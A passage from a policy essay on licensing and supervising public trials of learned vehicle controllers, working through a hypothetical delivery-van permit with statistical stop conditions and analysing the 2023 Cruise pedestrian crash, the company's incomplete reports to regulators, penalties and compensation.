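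Under Part 91, the aircraft has to stay in an assigned area until the operator shows that it is controllable at all its normal speeds and in every planned manoeuvre, and that it has no hazardous characteristics. This requirement suits a learned controller better than a mileage total, because the operator has to test the edges of the planned range. But other conditions may matter more than speed and manoeuvre. A camera-based controller might turn safely at noon and fail with the sun low in front of it. The FAA can attach further limits to the certificate, so it could ask for a demonstration in each kind of light.

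The European equivalent is a *permit to fly*, which lasts up to 12 months. It depends on approved flight conditions that specify the aircraft's configuration and any restrictions on its use. If a change invalidates them, the operator needs a new approval. Retraining the controller should normally count as such a change.

In some cases, an EASA-approved design organisation can approve the flight conditions itself, even if it belongs to the applicant. This saves time when experienced engineers make a familiar modification. A new learned controller isn't a familiar modification, so EASA should decide whether to approve its flight conditions.

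### Five decision rules

The most cautious rule would forbid any trial in public until the developer has shown that its controller is safe. Applied to every controller, this rule would amount to a ban, because some of the evidence can come only from such trials. It is still the right rule if nobody can limit the harm from a failure, as with a controller connected to a live power grid.

At the other extreme, developers could certify their own systems and pay for any harm later. They know their systems best and would not have to wait for official approval. American federal policy has some of these features. For nearly a decade, NHTSA has encouraged manufacturers to publish safety self-assessments. Covington reports that companies have tended to submit high-level descriptions, which NHTSA neither approves nor comments on.

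Self-certification relies on companies' fear of having to pay for the damage they cause. Suppose a start-up has $5 million of insurance and almost no other assets, and its trial has a 1 per cent chance of causing $50 million of damage. The expected damage is $500,000, but the start-up and its insurer can expect to pay only $50,000 of it. They have no financial reason to spend $200,000 on a precaution that would remove the risk. Some large companies that could pay still make poor decisions, as Uber did before the crash in Tempe.

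A fixed mileage requirement is easy to check and applies equally to every company, but it works best as a minimum because it encourages operators to drive the easiest miles they can find. A car could cover 50,000 miles on quiet suburban roads and meet only a few of the junctions it handles poorly. The requirement can also expose the public to risk for longer than necessary, since testers might learn more from 5,000 well-chosen miles.

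An authority that reviews a safety case can examine the dangers of a specific machine on a specific route. But the applicant writes the case to persuade, and two honest reviewers may disagree about whether a risk is "unreasonable". The authority can reduce both problems by setting numerical limits before it reads the application and by asking one reviewer to look only for reasons to refuse.

### Licensing in phases, like a new drug

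The remaining option comes from London and Danks, in *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles*. They start from the way regulators approve ordinary car parts. A test of brakes works because everyone knows the conditions in which the brakes have to operate. An automated car has to recognise for itself which situation it is in, and nobody can list all the situations in advance. London and Danks compare this with a new drug, which doctors have to study without knowing exactly when or why it works. They propose three phases:

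1. **Early testing** takes place in simulation and on closed sites. The developer looks for points of failure and builds a model that predicts where the vehicle will be reliable.
2. **Transitional testing** moves to real roads, starting in ideal conditions. The developer designs each test to answer a question, and records how often the vehicle meets something that its model didn't predict.
3. **Confirmatory testing** measures reliability in uncontrolled conditions. At first, trained engineers supervise the vehicle and record every intervention. Monitoring continues after approval.

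The approval covers the vehicle's hardware and software, as well as the places and situations the developer built it for. London and Danks give the example of a lorry that carries packages from a freight terminal to a few depots along controlled roads. If the same lorry starts delivering to any address in a city, it needs a new evaluation even though no part of it has changed.

California's stages differ mainly in who is in the vehicle, while London and Danks's phases differ in what the developer is trying to learn. Suppose two companies each drive 50,000 miles with a safety driver. One follows its ordinary delivery routes, and the other seeks out low sun, roadworks and parked lorries that hide pedestrians. Both meet California's mileage requirement, but only the second has done much of what London and Danks ask for.

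The comparison with drug trials has limits because trial volunteers can consent, whereas most other road users can't. London and Danks accept this but reply that some learning on public roads is unavoidable, so an agency that can adjust or stop the experiment protects the public better.

A developer may also update a learned controller every week, whereas an approved pill keeps the same ingredients. London and Danks want a new evaluation after any change to the system. If each evaluation took a month, evaluations could never keep up with weekly updates. An authority could relax this requirement for updates that leave the safeguards and trial conditions unchanged.

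The best arrangement is probably phased licensing, with a safety case reviewed before each phase, a modest minimum mileage, and liability for whatever the review misses. It demands more from the authority than any of the other rules. London and Danks expect political resistance because the costs would fall on a few developers while the benefits would be spread across everyone else.

### Whether delay costs lives

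The strongest argument against careful licensing is that delay also kills people. Suppose automated cars would eventually prevent 1,000 deaths a year. If licensing delays this by a year, 1,000 more people die. By comparison, a small supervised trial might have less than a one-in-100 chance of killing anyone.

London and Danks concede that their system would slow some development, but think its benefits more than make up for this. When they wrote, they could also say that nobody had the real-world data to judge how much safer automated cars would be. That reply is weaker today, because comparisons with human drivers show far fewer injuries for Waymo's cars. But those results come from one company's system, and are little evidence of how safe a new applicant's controller would be if it has never driven in traffic.

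The calculation also assumes that each month of review delays the whole benefit by a month. If one of ten competing companies waits three months for a permit, the other nine can continue. A bad trial can also cause delay. London and Danks warn that accidents may make people distrust the whole industry, and the crash in Tempe halted Uber's tests in Arizona.

Tests also raise a question of fairness, because the residents of a test street take the risk now, while the people whose lives the technology saves may live in another city ten years later. Adding up the lives ignores this difference and treats everyone as one person accepting a small danger today for a larger benefit tomorrow. But the people who will die in ordinary crashes during a delay haven't agreed to the delay either. The unfairness is therefore a good reason to limit the risk to each resident, but not to leave an application unread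 for a year. An authority can save time by hiring more reviewers.

Competition between places adds to the pressure on permit authorities. The trade publication CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* reports that California had lost considerable ground to Texas and Arizona, which already had rules for testing and deploying driverless lorries. If operators move to wherever permits are easiest to get, a strict authority protects its own residents, but the operators may put other people at risk instead.

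### An application for a delivery van

Suppose a company has trained a controller for an electric delivery van. It has tested the van on a closed course and now wants to use it across a town. The road authority follows the phased approach and grants much less than the company requests:

| | Requested | First permit |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 10 vans | 2 vans |
| Supervision | Remote only | A trained safety driver in each van |
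| Area | Any address in town | A 3.5 km route linking a depot and five parcel lockers |
| Conditions | Day and night, all weather | Dry weekdays from 10 a.m. to 2 p.m., when children are in school |
| Top speed | 50 km/h | 30 km/h, and 20 km/h at one blind corner |
| Total distance | 300,000 km | 4,000 km |
| Duration | One year | Three months |

**The distance limit** is based on an estimate of the possible harm. Human drivers in the United States cause about one reported injury per 2.1 million kilometres. As a precaution, the authority assumes that the van is ten times as dangerous. On that assumption, the trial the company requested would cause about 1.4 injuries, compared with 0.02 under the first permit. The American average is only a rough guide to a short urban route, but it would have to be far too low for the first permit to cause 1.4 injuries.

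**The speed limits** follow from how fast the safety drivers react. In surprise tests on the closed course, the slowest took two seconds to brake. The van's brakes slow it by 6 metres per second every second. At the blind corner the driver can see 15 metres ahead, so the highest safe speed is 6 metres per second:

6 × 2 + 6² ÷ (2 × 6) = 15 metres

That is 21.6 km/h, which the authority rounds down to 20. On the rest of the route the limit is 30 km/h, because the van needs about 22.5 metres to stop from that speed and the driver can see at least 25 metres ahead. A governor on the motor enforces both limits.

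The company expects someone to cross in front of a van about once every 4 kilometres, which gives roughly 1,000 crossings. It has to record the software version, the predicted and actual stopping points and the sensor data for each crossing. If the safety driver intervenes, the company replays the event in a simulator to find out whether the van would have stopped without the driver.

The authority writes the conditions for a second permit before the first run:

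- The vans have met at least 1,000 crossings, and the 95 per cent bound on the share at which they would have failed to stop is below 0.5 per cent.
- In at least 95 per cent of the other crossings, the van stopped within half a metre of the predicted point.
- The monitor and backup controller have passed every fault-injection test with the software version that the company wants to use next.
- No van has hit a person.

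With 1,000 crossings, the first condition allows one failure. The bound is 0.3 per cent with no failures, about 0.47 per cent with one and about 0.63 per cent with two.

After 4,000 kilometres, the vans have met 1,040 crossings and the safety drivers have intervened at 11 of them. According to the replays, the van would have stopped in time in nine of those cases. In the other two, it would have hit a pedestrian who stepped out from behind a parked lorry. The bound is about 0.61 per cent, so the authority refuses the second permit even though nobody was hurt.

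The company replies that both failures had the same cause and that it has since retrained the controller to recognise partly hidden pedestrians. It asks the authority not to count the two failures. The authority declines, because retraining may have changed how the van behaves at other crossings. It offers the company another 4,000 kilometres with the new version on the same terms, but the van must first stop for a dummy that emerges from behind a lorry in 50 different positions on the closed course.

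The new version passes the test with the dummy and then handles 1,000 crossings without a failure. The authority checks the other conditions and grants the second permit, which covers every address within 2 kilometres of the depot. The van is unchanged, but it will now encounter driveways and narrow streets, so the company first has to test it on these on the closed course. The safety drivers stay in the vans because a failure rate of three in 1,000 crossings is still possible and would be intolerable without them. The crossings were also all on one route, so the record may be weaker evidence than the calculation suggests.

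A van that fails at one crossing in 200 still has about a 4 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 crossings with no more than one failure, so the authority allows only two attempts. After that, the company has to submit a new application with a new safety case.

In California, the first 4,000 kilometres would count as about 2,500 of the 50,000 miles the company needs before driverless testing. In the EU, the company would need a member state with a framework under Article 60a, and its three-month trial would fit within the six-month limit.

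### Checking the evidence

The authority in this example relies heavily on the company's own replays. If the simulator makes the brakes slightly too strong, a near collision will look like an unnecessary intervention, and the authority may approve a test it would otherwise have refused. The authority could repeat the 11 replays with braking figures it has measured on the actual vans.

It could also choose recordings at random and compare them with the company's summary. If the company has misclassified 2 per cent of its runs, a random sample of 150 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The sample has to come from the complete set of recordings, because a company that selects the runs itself can leave out unfavourable ones.

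California's DMV can ask outside experts to review a safety case, under contracts that require them to protect trade secrets. These experts can judge whether the argument makes sense, but they may not notice if the safety case omits a failed test. London and Danks would give the agency the power to demand all the data from every stage of design and testing. The agency wouldn't have to read it all to benefit, because a company that knows any file could be requested has less reason to leave out a bad result.

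The authority also needs tests that the applicant hasn't prepared for. London and Danks suggest that an agency could use what it learns from many applicants to design its own simulations and road tests, and then share them. If it shares every test, developers can train their controllers to pass them. It should therefore publish examples of each kind of test and keep the exact cases secret. For the van, it might disclose that pedestrians will emerge from behind vehicles, but not their positions, clothing or timing.

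Independent people are harder to find because many of those who understand learned controllers work for developers, used to do so or hope to. London and Danks acknowledge the danger of *regulatory capture*, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. An authority can reduce this danger by choosing the reviewers itself, paying them from a levy on all applicants and making them disclose recent employers. It could also pair a machine-learning specialist with someone from another field, such as a flight test engineer, who is used to asking why a result differed from its prediction.

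California's draft fee of $3,600 would pay for very little of a specialist's time, so the rest of the cost has to come from elsewhere in the budget. A small country may receive too few applications to justify a permanent team. Article 60a lets member states adopt a joint framework, which several of them could use to share reviewers, secret tests and records of past failures. A company that had failed a test in one of these countries would then find it harder to start again in another without disclosing the failure.

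## Suspension, incident reporting and compensation

An authority that grants a permit should write into it, before the first run, the conditions that would end it. After that, the operator has reasons to call any failure an exception, because an idle trial costs money and almost every failure has some unusual detail. The delivery company in the previous section argued that its two failures had one cause, which it had already fixed. That may have been true, but the authority could point to a limit that both sides had known from the start.

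Written conditions also help the operator's staff, because a safety driver who ends a run under a written rule doesn't have to convince her manager that the danger was real.

### Stopping at once and stopping for review

Some events should stop a trial before anyone discusses how serious they are. Others are warnings that somebody needs to examine within a set time. For the delivery van, the permit could divide them like this:

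| Stop at once | Review within two working days |
|---|---|
| The van hits or injures a person | The safety drivers intervene more often than predicted |
| The monitor, the backup controller or the recorder stops working | Stopping points differ from the simulation by more than half a metre |
| The van leaves its permitted route, hours or weather | A near miss occurs that the hazard analysis didn't foresee |

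A driver or a computer can immediately recognise everything in the first column. An injury should stop the trial even if another road user seems to be at fault, because the van may have made the injury worse.

The permit also has to specify what stopping a test involves. After a collision, a test van should stay where it is until someone has checked that nobody is underneath. After a monitor failure on an empty road, the safety driver can take the van back to the depot. With a software agent, the operator should cut the network connection but preserve the machine's memory and logs for investigators.

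### False alarms from a numerical trigger

Suppose the company predicts that the safety driver will have to intervene at 1 per cent of crossings. The permit requires a review after any block of 100 crossings with four or more interventions. If the prediction is right and the crossings are independent, the chance of this happening in one block is

1 − (0.366 + 0.370 + 0.185 + 0.061) = 0.018

The numbers in brackets are the probabilities of zero, one, two and three interventions. A trial with 1,000 crossings has ten blocks, so a van that performs exactly as predicted has a 17 per cent chance of at least one review. Other triggers give these results:

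| Interventions that trigger a review | Chance of a false alarm during the trial | Chance of catching a van with a 5% intervention rate in its first 100 crossings |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 56% | 88% |
| 4 or more | 17% | 74% |
| 5 or more | 3% | 56% |

A threshold of four seems reasonable if a review takes two days. It would be too strict for revoking the permit, since about one sound van in six would lose it by chance. The permit should also state how to count, because the chance of a false alarm roughly doubles if the company checks the latest 100 crossings after every crossing instead of once per block.

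### The Cruise crash

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023 one of them badly injured a pedestrian. The car was operating under a deployment permit rather than in a trial, but the authorities depended on the company for information just as they would in a trial.

California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) gives the regulator's account. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators and the engineering firm Exponent to analyse the crash. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with the state's utilities commission.

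At about 9.30 p.m., a woman was crossing a street against a "Do Not Walk" signal when a human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of the Cruise car in the next lane. The Nissan's driver fled. Exponent calculated that the Cruise car could have avoided her only by starting to brake at least 0.78 seconds before contact, when she had just landed in its lane. It started braking 0.25 seconds before contact and hit her at about 18.6 mph. Its software had checked whether the woman or the Nissan would cross the car's path, but not whether they might collide with each other.

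The Cruise car ran over the woman and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph. The car had not detected that she was there, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. Cruise's preliminary explanation was that its remote assistance centre had classed the crash as a minor collision, and the car was designed to pull over after one. Pulling over is often sensible, since a car that stops in its lane can block an ambulance, but here it probably made the woman's injuries worse.

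### What Cruise told the authorities

More than 100 Cruise employees had heard about the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October. Notes from a preparatory meeting show that a company lawyer considered it the "biggest issue candidly". But Cruise's staff didn't describe the dragging themselves, because they planned to play a 45-second video of the whole crash and wait for questions.

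| Authority | At the meeting on 3 October | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Connection problems kept officials from seeing the dragging | Received the full video that afternoon, but no written account of the dragging until 3 November |
| California DMV | Saw a video that ended at the first stop, according to the DMV | Heard about the dragging from another agency and received the full video on 13 October |
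| San Francisco's police, fire and transport agencies | Saw the full video and discussed the dragging, according to Cruise employees | Needed no correction |

Cruise disputes the DMV's account. Most of its employees at that meeting recalled that the full video was shown, one agreed with the DMV, and an examination of the presenter's computer was inconclusive. Quinn Emanuel thinks Cruise probably did show the full video, but it interviewed 88 current and former Cruise employees and contractors and no regulators. Either way, nobody from Cruise told the DMV at the meeting that the car had started moving again.

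The written reports to NHTSA omitted the dragging for more ordinary reasons. A paralegal who said he didn't know about the dragging drafted the one-day report. He sent it for approval to colleagues, including two lawyers who had attended the NHTSA meeting, and nobody discussed adding the dragging. Before the ten-day report, he asked whether there was any news about the incident or the woman's condition. A colleague replied "Unfortunately no", referring to her condition, and the paralegal reported no updates. Cruise also did not send the DMV a written description on the DMV's collision form, because it believed the form applied only to cars with a testing permit.

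Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. But ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California agreed to defer prosecution for three years. A company may accept such an agreement to avoid a trial, so it isn't equivalent to a verdict, but this one makes it harder to believe that the omission was only a mistake.

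### Suspension and penalties

The DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits on 24 October after finding that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. For the three weeks before the suspension, Cruise could legally run cars that might have dragged someone else in the same way. NHTSA had received the full video ten days before the DMV did, so a rule requiring agencies to share crash recordings could have shortened this period.

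Cruise then stopped its driverless operations nationwide. A month after the crash, it recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software, according to Michelle Chapman of the Associated Press (2024).

Cruise's fines were small compared with its operating losses. Claims Journal (2024) reports that Cruise paid the California Public Utilities Commission $112,500, the maximum, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which it withheld information. It had first offered $75,000, and the commission asked why it shouldn't pay more. Cruise also agreed to pay $1.5 million under NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024 and a criminal fine of $500,000. The three penalties total about $2.1 million. KQED reports that the robotaxi business had accumulated more than $10 billion in operating losses since 2016, or over $3 million a day, so the penalties came to less than an average day's loss.

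A company tempted to hide a failure will compare the likely fine with the cost of a suspension. Fines of this size would hardly deter it, so a permit should make withholding information sufficient grounds for immediate suspension.

### Getting the data directly

Both regulators relied on Cruise for the evidence. NHTSA found the omissions in the written reports only by watching video it had requested from the company. Similarly, some outsiders affected by software agents in 2026 learned what had happened only when the developer told them.

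Cruise's employees had five versions of the crash video within about nine hours, lasting 4, 12, 14, 21 and 45 seconds. A permit can prevent arguments about which version an authority saw by requiring the operator to send the original recording within a few hours. The recording should run from 30 seconds before the event until someone switches the vehicle off. The report form should require a description of every movement of the vehicle during that time, because an operator might otherwise describe only the first impact. A named manager who has watched the whole recording should sign the form.

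### Powers now in force

California's new rules let the DMV restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speed or driving in certain weather when public safety requires it, instead of suspending the company's permit. Emergency officials can also order automated cars out of an area, and the company has to direct the cars to leave within two minutes.

Such restrictions work when a fault depends on the restricted condition. For example, the DMV could ban driving in heavy rain after a car enters a flooded road. They would have been a poor response to the Cruise crash, because a car that can't detect a person underneath it could drag someone at low speed on a dry day. A smaller fleet would have made a second case less likely, but only a full suspension or a change to the pullover manoeuvre would have protected the next person trapped under a car.

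Since July 2026, police in California have been able to issue a notice when an automated car appears to break a traffic law. The manufacturer has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington. The DMV can also demand information about risky behaviour that hasn't caused a crash. These powers give the DMV sources other than the company's own reports, though police will see only a small share of the driving.

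In the EU, the amended AI Act lets authorities inspect real-world tests without warning, on site or remotely. According to the text published by Osborne Clarke, an operator that identifies a serious incident must report it and take immediate measures to reduce the danger. If it can't reduce the danger, it must suspend the test until it can, or end the test. It must also have a procedure for promptly recalling the system if it ends the test this way. For cars, trains and certain aircraft, these rules apply through the national frameworks under Article 60a.

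The Act lets the operator decide first whether to stop a test. After a crash like Cruise's, a company could install a software update, declare the danger reduced and continue testing. A national authority should therefore require its own approval before any test resumes after an injury. In a regulatory sandbox, the authority can itself suspend the test, temporarily or permanently, if no effective remedy is possible.

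A serious incident under the Act includes a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A van that stops 10 centimetres from a child has caused none of these. The test plan therefore needs its own requirement to report near misses.

### Evidence for a restart

California's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) explains that a suspension has no set length. Cruise had to show that it had corrected the deficiencies that led to its suspension. This is better than a fixed period, which could end before the fault is corrected. But the authority should tell the operator early what evidence it will accept, or the suspension could drag on without either side knowing how to end it.

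Driving more miles without injuring a pedestrian would have been of little use to Cruise. According to Quinn Emanuel's report, the crash was the first pedestrian injury involving one of its cars in over five million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate was no higher than one in five million miles, Cruise would have needed about 15 million miles without such an injury. On a closed course, the company could place a dummy under or beside the car in 300 different positions. If the car never moved off, the company could be equally confident that its failure rate in such situations was no higher than about 1 per cent.

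An operator that wants to restart should provide:

- an explanation of the cause that outside engineers have checked against the original recordings;
- a test in which the old software reproduces the failure and the new software prevents it;
- repeated tests of everything else that the change could affect, such as whether the car still clears the road after a minor scrape;
- a search of past runs for the same fault.

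When a suspended trial resumes, it should have fewer vehicles and a safety driver in each. The requirements can be lighter after a false alarm. For example, if four interventions trigger a review of a van, and replays show that it would have stopped safely each time, the van can continue under the same permit.

Because a software update can't correct a company's failure to report, NHTSA's order required Cruise to submit a plan for better reporting and to list its software updates, known traffic violations and safety measurements every 90 days. Cruise also had to say which results would require it to reduce its operations. This was a stop condition set in advance, although Cruise chose the benchmarks and NHTSA only had to agree on the metrics for reporting them. GM gave up the robotaxi business soon afterwards, so there is little evidence of how well the arrangement would have worked.

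### Who pays an injured bystander

Under *fault liability*, an injured person has to show that someone was careless. This is difficult with a learned controller, because a developer can follow good practice and still produce a network that fails, and because the operator holds most of the evidence. Under *strict liability*, the injured person only has to show that the activity or product covered by the law caused the injury. Which rule applies depends on the country or state.

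Even under strict liability, the parties can dispute what caused an injury. In the Cruise case, the Nissan's impact, the Cruise car's impact and the dragging could each have injured the woman, and a court might have had to decide which caused each injury. The Nissan's driver had fled and might never have paid. Fortune (2024) reports, from an unnamed source, that Cruise settled with her for between $8 million and $12 million, but the settlement doesn't show how a court would have divided the blame.

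The right to compensation is worth little if the operator can't pay. California requires manufacturers to have insurance, a surety bond or self-insurance to show that they can pay damages. An insurer pays up to the policy's limit, and a surety company promises to pay a fixed sum if the manufacturer doesn't. A self-insured manufacturer relies on its own funds, which may be gone when the injured person needs them. The $5 million required by the state's draft testing rules is less than the reported settlement with one pedestrian. An authority should consider the worst plausible crash, including one with several victims, when setting the amount.

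The AI Act makes operators of real-world tests liable under existing EU and national law. Companies in a regulatory sandbox also remain liable to third parties, but they face no administrative fines for breaking the Act if they keep to the agreed plan and follow the authority's guidance in good faith. This distinction is sensible because the state can waive its own fines to encourage supervised testing, whereas damages belong to the injured person.

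### Payment without proof of fault

In a *no-fault* scheme, an insurer or a fund pays anyone the trial injures, without asking whether the operator was careless or the vehicle defective. The main argument for it is fairness. A bystander never agreed to the trial and may gain nothing from it, so she shouldn't have to spend years in court proving that a neural network was faulty. Operators may also report failures more openly if admitting them doesn't determine whether they have to pay.

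For the delivery van, the authority's cautious estimate was 0.02 injuries under the first permit and 1.4 under the trial the company requested. If an injury costs $500,000 on average, the expected payments are $10,000 and $700,000. A premium based on these figures would give the company a reason to start with a small trial. But an insurer knows as little as the authority about a new controller's true failure rate, so a low premium is not evidence that the controller is safe.

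No-fault schemes also have weaknesses. Someone still has to decide whether the trial caused the injury. A fixed scale of payments can leave a badly injured person with too little, so she should keep the right to sue for the rest. If all operators pay the same contribution, careful ones subsidise careless ones. The fund can reduce this subsidy by charging operators more after an incident and reclaiming its costs from those that broke their permits.

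Compensation can't replace limits on risk. If operators could run any trial whose damage they could afford to pay for, a rich company could endanger people whom a poorer company would have to protect. The authority should first decide whether the risk is acceptable, and then require compensation for any harm that still occurs.

Victims also have to know they were harmed before they can claim compensation. A pedestrian hit by a van usually knows, but customers whose data an agent copied during a test may never find out. The operator should therefore have to identify and notify everyone affected, at its own expense, before the authority allows it to restart testing.
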